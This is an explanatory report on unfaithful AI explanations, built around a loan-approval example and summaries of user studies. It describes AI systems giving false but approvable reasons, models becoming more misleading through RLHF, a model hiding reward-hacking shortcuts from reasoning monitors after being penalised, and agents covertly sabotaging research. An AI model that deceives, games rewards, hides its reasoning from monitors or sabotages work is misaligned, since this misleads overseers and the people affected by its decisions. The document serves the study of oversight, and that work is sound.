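False explanations may also be most common where they do the most harm. If a system's explanations are merely inaccurate, there is no particular reason to expect more errors when its decisions are bad. But if developers reward explanations that overseers approve of, training could produce that pattern. Loan officers will approve of "high income and low debt" more readily than "favoured postcode", so training would favour the first explanation even when the second is true. A system with an aim that its principals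 would reject could also give acceptable but false reasons, because reporting the aim would get its decisions rejected.

When software computes a sufficient reason from the system, it checks that no applicant who shares the stated facts would get a different decision, so the reason's correctness doesn't depend on anyone's approval. But when a language model generates an account of its own decision, no step checks that account against the computation behind the decision. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) note in *Don't Be Fooled* that such accounts can differ from the model's decision process.

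The guarantee applies only to the version of the system that the software analysed. If the bank retrains the system, the old reasons may no longer be correct.

### Testing an explanation by rerunning the case

An officer who can resubmit applications can test a written explanation without knowing how the system works. Suppose each file also records whether the applicant has a steady job, which the system ignores. Ruth has one and Colin doesn't. The table gives a false example of each form of explanation and a way to expose it.

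| Form | False explanation | Test | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Colin's low income was enough to guarantee refusal | Keep his low income and vary everything else | Any approval |
| Necessary | Ruth's approval depended on her high income | Change only her income | The system still approves her |
| Minimal | Ruth's approval was guaranteed by her income, debt and steady job, and by nothing less | Keep her income and debt, and vary everything else | The system approves every version |
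| Contrastive | The system approved another low earner and refused Colin because she had a steady job | Give Colin a steady job | The system still refuses him |

The officer can refute the false claim about Ruth's income with one rerun, as with a false counterfactual. The result also shows that something else must have secured her approval.

The false claim about Colin's income is much harder to refute. Only 1% of applicants live in a favoured postcode, so if the officer varies Colin's other details at random, only one rerun in a hundred will end in approval. He would need 299 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one approval, but only one rerun if he thought to try a favoured postcode. Random testing is therefore weakest when a false explanation conceals a rarely used rule.

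Testing whether an explanation is minimal has the opposite difficulty. One reversal shows that a fact was needed, but to show that it wasn't needed, the officer has to rule out every possible reversal. If the arguments in a two-sided explanation concern only whether the applicant deserves the loan, the officer can't test them by rerunning the case and has to check them against evidence.

Passing one of these tests doesn't make an explanation faithful. "High income and low debt were enough" is true of Ruth and would pass every rerun, even if the software used neither. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, so a single reversal may be chance. The officer would have to run both versions several times. A system that could distinguish a test from a real application might also behave well only during the test.

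### How people respond to incorrect explanations

People usually read an explanation and decide whether to believe it without running such tests. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) studied how incorrect explanations affect that decision by asking 136 people to identify birds from photographs. A short quiz divided them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each person named 12 birds alone, then saw an AI's answer with an explanation and could change their own answer. Some people saw a written description as the explanation, and others saw three photographs of birds that the AI classed as similar.

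The AI identified half the birds correctly. Half of its explanations were correct, both when its answer was right and when it was wrong. An explanation counted as correct if it fitted the AI's answer. An incorrect description might mention a grey head when the species the AI named doesn't have one, and an incorrect set of photographs included at least two birds of other species.

When experts started with the right answer and the AI then gave a wrong one, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs didn't fit the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if they did. Written descriptions didn't produce this pattern. Three matching photographs of the wrong species made a wrong answer look well supported, while a mixed set was a sign that the answer might be wrong. The mixed set may even have been the more faithful explanation, if it showed that the AI had confused several species.

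Mismatched explanations also made people less willing to accept the AI's right answers. Across all participants, the correctness of the explanation had no significant effect on final accuracy, which suggests that a visible mismatch mostly made people more suspicious. Non-experts' accuracy seemed to drop the most. With photographs, they were right 49.3% of the time when the explanation was correct and 36.7% when it wasn't. With written descriptions, the figures were 48.8% and 42.9%.

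The researchers also tested whether people who prefer words to pictures are more vulnerable to incorrect written explanations. These verbal thinkers were right 63.5% of the time with correct descriptions and 51.0% with incorrect ones, the largest drop of any group. But they had already done worse on the second set of birds before they saw any explanation, at 35.4% compared with 43.8%, so only about four points of the 12.5-point gap appeared after the AI's help. Only 69 people saw written descriptions, and they were divided into four thinking styles, so a four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

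### Right answers with wrong reasons

Ruth's approval would look right even if the explanation for it were false. *Don't Be Fooled* focuses on a similar case, in which correct advice comes with an incorrect explanation. In its experiment, 160 people classified buildings by architectural style. One group worked without AI, and the others saw an AI's answer alone, with a correct explanation, or with an incorrect one. Everyone later did the task without help.

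People who saw incorrect explanations did worse both while the AI was helping them and later, when they worked alone. Their accounts of how to tell the styles apart also contained flawed reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect. Checking only the AI's answers would have revealed nothing wrong with its advice.

Similarly, a loan officer who read a hundred correct approvals with false reasons might learn a false account of how the system works and judge new decisions by it. But the experiment measured what people learned about buildings, not whether they could tell that an explanation was false.

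In a study using logic puzzles, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) also paired accurate advice with misleading explanations. They found that the explanations influenced people's decisions, and they call this the "XAI halo effect" (XAI stands for explainable AI).

False explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants saw what the researchers call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but don't reflect how the AI reached its prediction. They were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. Most people have opinions about pop songs, so they may have found it easy to disagree with the AI. They might defer to it more on a subject they know less about.

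### Explanations that argue for a falsehood

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested explanations that a language model had written to support the wrong answer. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI called the item true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of this feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw an explanation.

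A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32 points. Deceptive explanations also reduced belief in true headlines more than deceptive verdicts alone did. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. People who said they knew a lot about a headline's subject believed false headlines slightly more when a deceptive explanation supported them.

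Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones. They hadn't originally planned this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect people's initial beliefs. Someone who already believes a true headline has much more room to change their rating when a deceptive AI denies it than when an honest AI confirms it.

At least one label was also wrong. A published trivia example marks "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. This doesn't undermine the main results, which concern headlines, but it shows how easily even researchers can mislabel an explanation.

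People believed false headlines less (by 0.35 points) when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid, but there was no significant effect for true headlines. An explanation is logically invalid if its claims could all be true and its conclusion still false. For example, a television network may have supported a politician without planning to expand because of that support. Checking the logic wouldn't help with Ruth's approval, because "She has a high income and low debt, and our policy is to approve such applicants" is a valid argument whether or not the system followed the policy.

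### Training on human approval

In Danry's experiment, the researchers deliberately asked for false arguments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training can make wrong answers more convincing without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce output that people rate highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the model can improve its score by becoming more persuasive instead of more accurate.

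The researchers compared small language models before and after this kind of training. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for the answer. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Each question-answering model learned from human judgements collected either on the same task or on general conversations. There weren't enough human ratings of programs, so the programming model's reward came from simple tests like those people had used in a pilot study.

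| Task | Rise in approval | People's error rate | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on general judgements | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 points more |

The models became barely more accurate, but people approved their output more often. The last column measures overreliance by comparing the models only on problems that both versions got wrong. After the models were trained on task-specific judgements, people's error rate on the questions was above 50%, which is worse than random guessing because each question had two possible answers.

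The time limit probably made people rely more on the arguments. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. An officer with time to read the whole file might be harder to mislead. The models also had only about seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the percentages don't describe today's systems.

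Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the problem with a probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for warning signs. Earlier research had used this method on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. There, the probe ranked a flawed output as more suspicious than a sound one 99.3% of the time. It did no better than chance on the errors that had become persuasive through ordinary training. Research on misaligned decisions usually relies on planted flaws, and a method that detects those may miss flaws that nobody planted.

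### When written reasoning leaves something out

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning looks more promising to an overseer than an explanation written afterwards, because the model may use it to reach its decision. But it can still omit something that influenced the decision, and training can make such omissions more common.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example that Google found by accident. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. It is a modest form of misalignment, since the model is pursuing an aim that its developers would reject.

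Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run, separate from any production model. Over the course of training, language about shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

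We can use these figures to estimate how much reassurance a clean record provides. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a solution uses a shortcut, and that models never mention shortcuts they haven't taken. If the reasoning mentions none, the probability of a shortcut becomes

m / (1 + m),

where m is the share of shortcuts that go unmentioned. At the start of training, a clean record would have lowered the reviewer's estimate from 50% to about 10%. By the end, it would have lowered it only to 27%. Reading the reasoning was still worthwhile, since the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, but silence had become much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise models for what they write in their reasoning.

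Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. Cheng notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored higher than any current model on a test of how well models control what they write in their reasoning. A model with that ability could presumably keep information out of its written reasoning. Some of the reasoning may also never appear as text. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which relays press reports, OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it operate outside the usual step-by-step thinking.

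Researchers at Anthropic treat a model's written reasoning as one piece of evidence among several because, as they warn, citing studies from 2023 and 2025, it may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its decision. In their investigation of harmful behaviour by AI agents, models covertly sabotaged AI research when they objected to the experiment. To interpret such cases, the researchers also considered what the model appeared to believe and what alternatives it had, and examined how its behaviour changed in similar runs or when they removed part of the set-up.

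A model that fails to notice a harm needs different safeguards from one that notices and goes ahead, but both might give the same innocent account of a damaged experiment. If the damage appears only in runs where the model has something to object to, a simple mistake is much less likely to be the cause.
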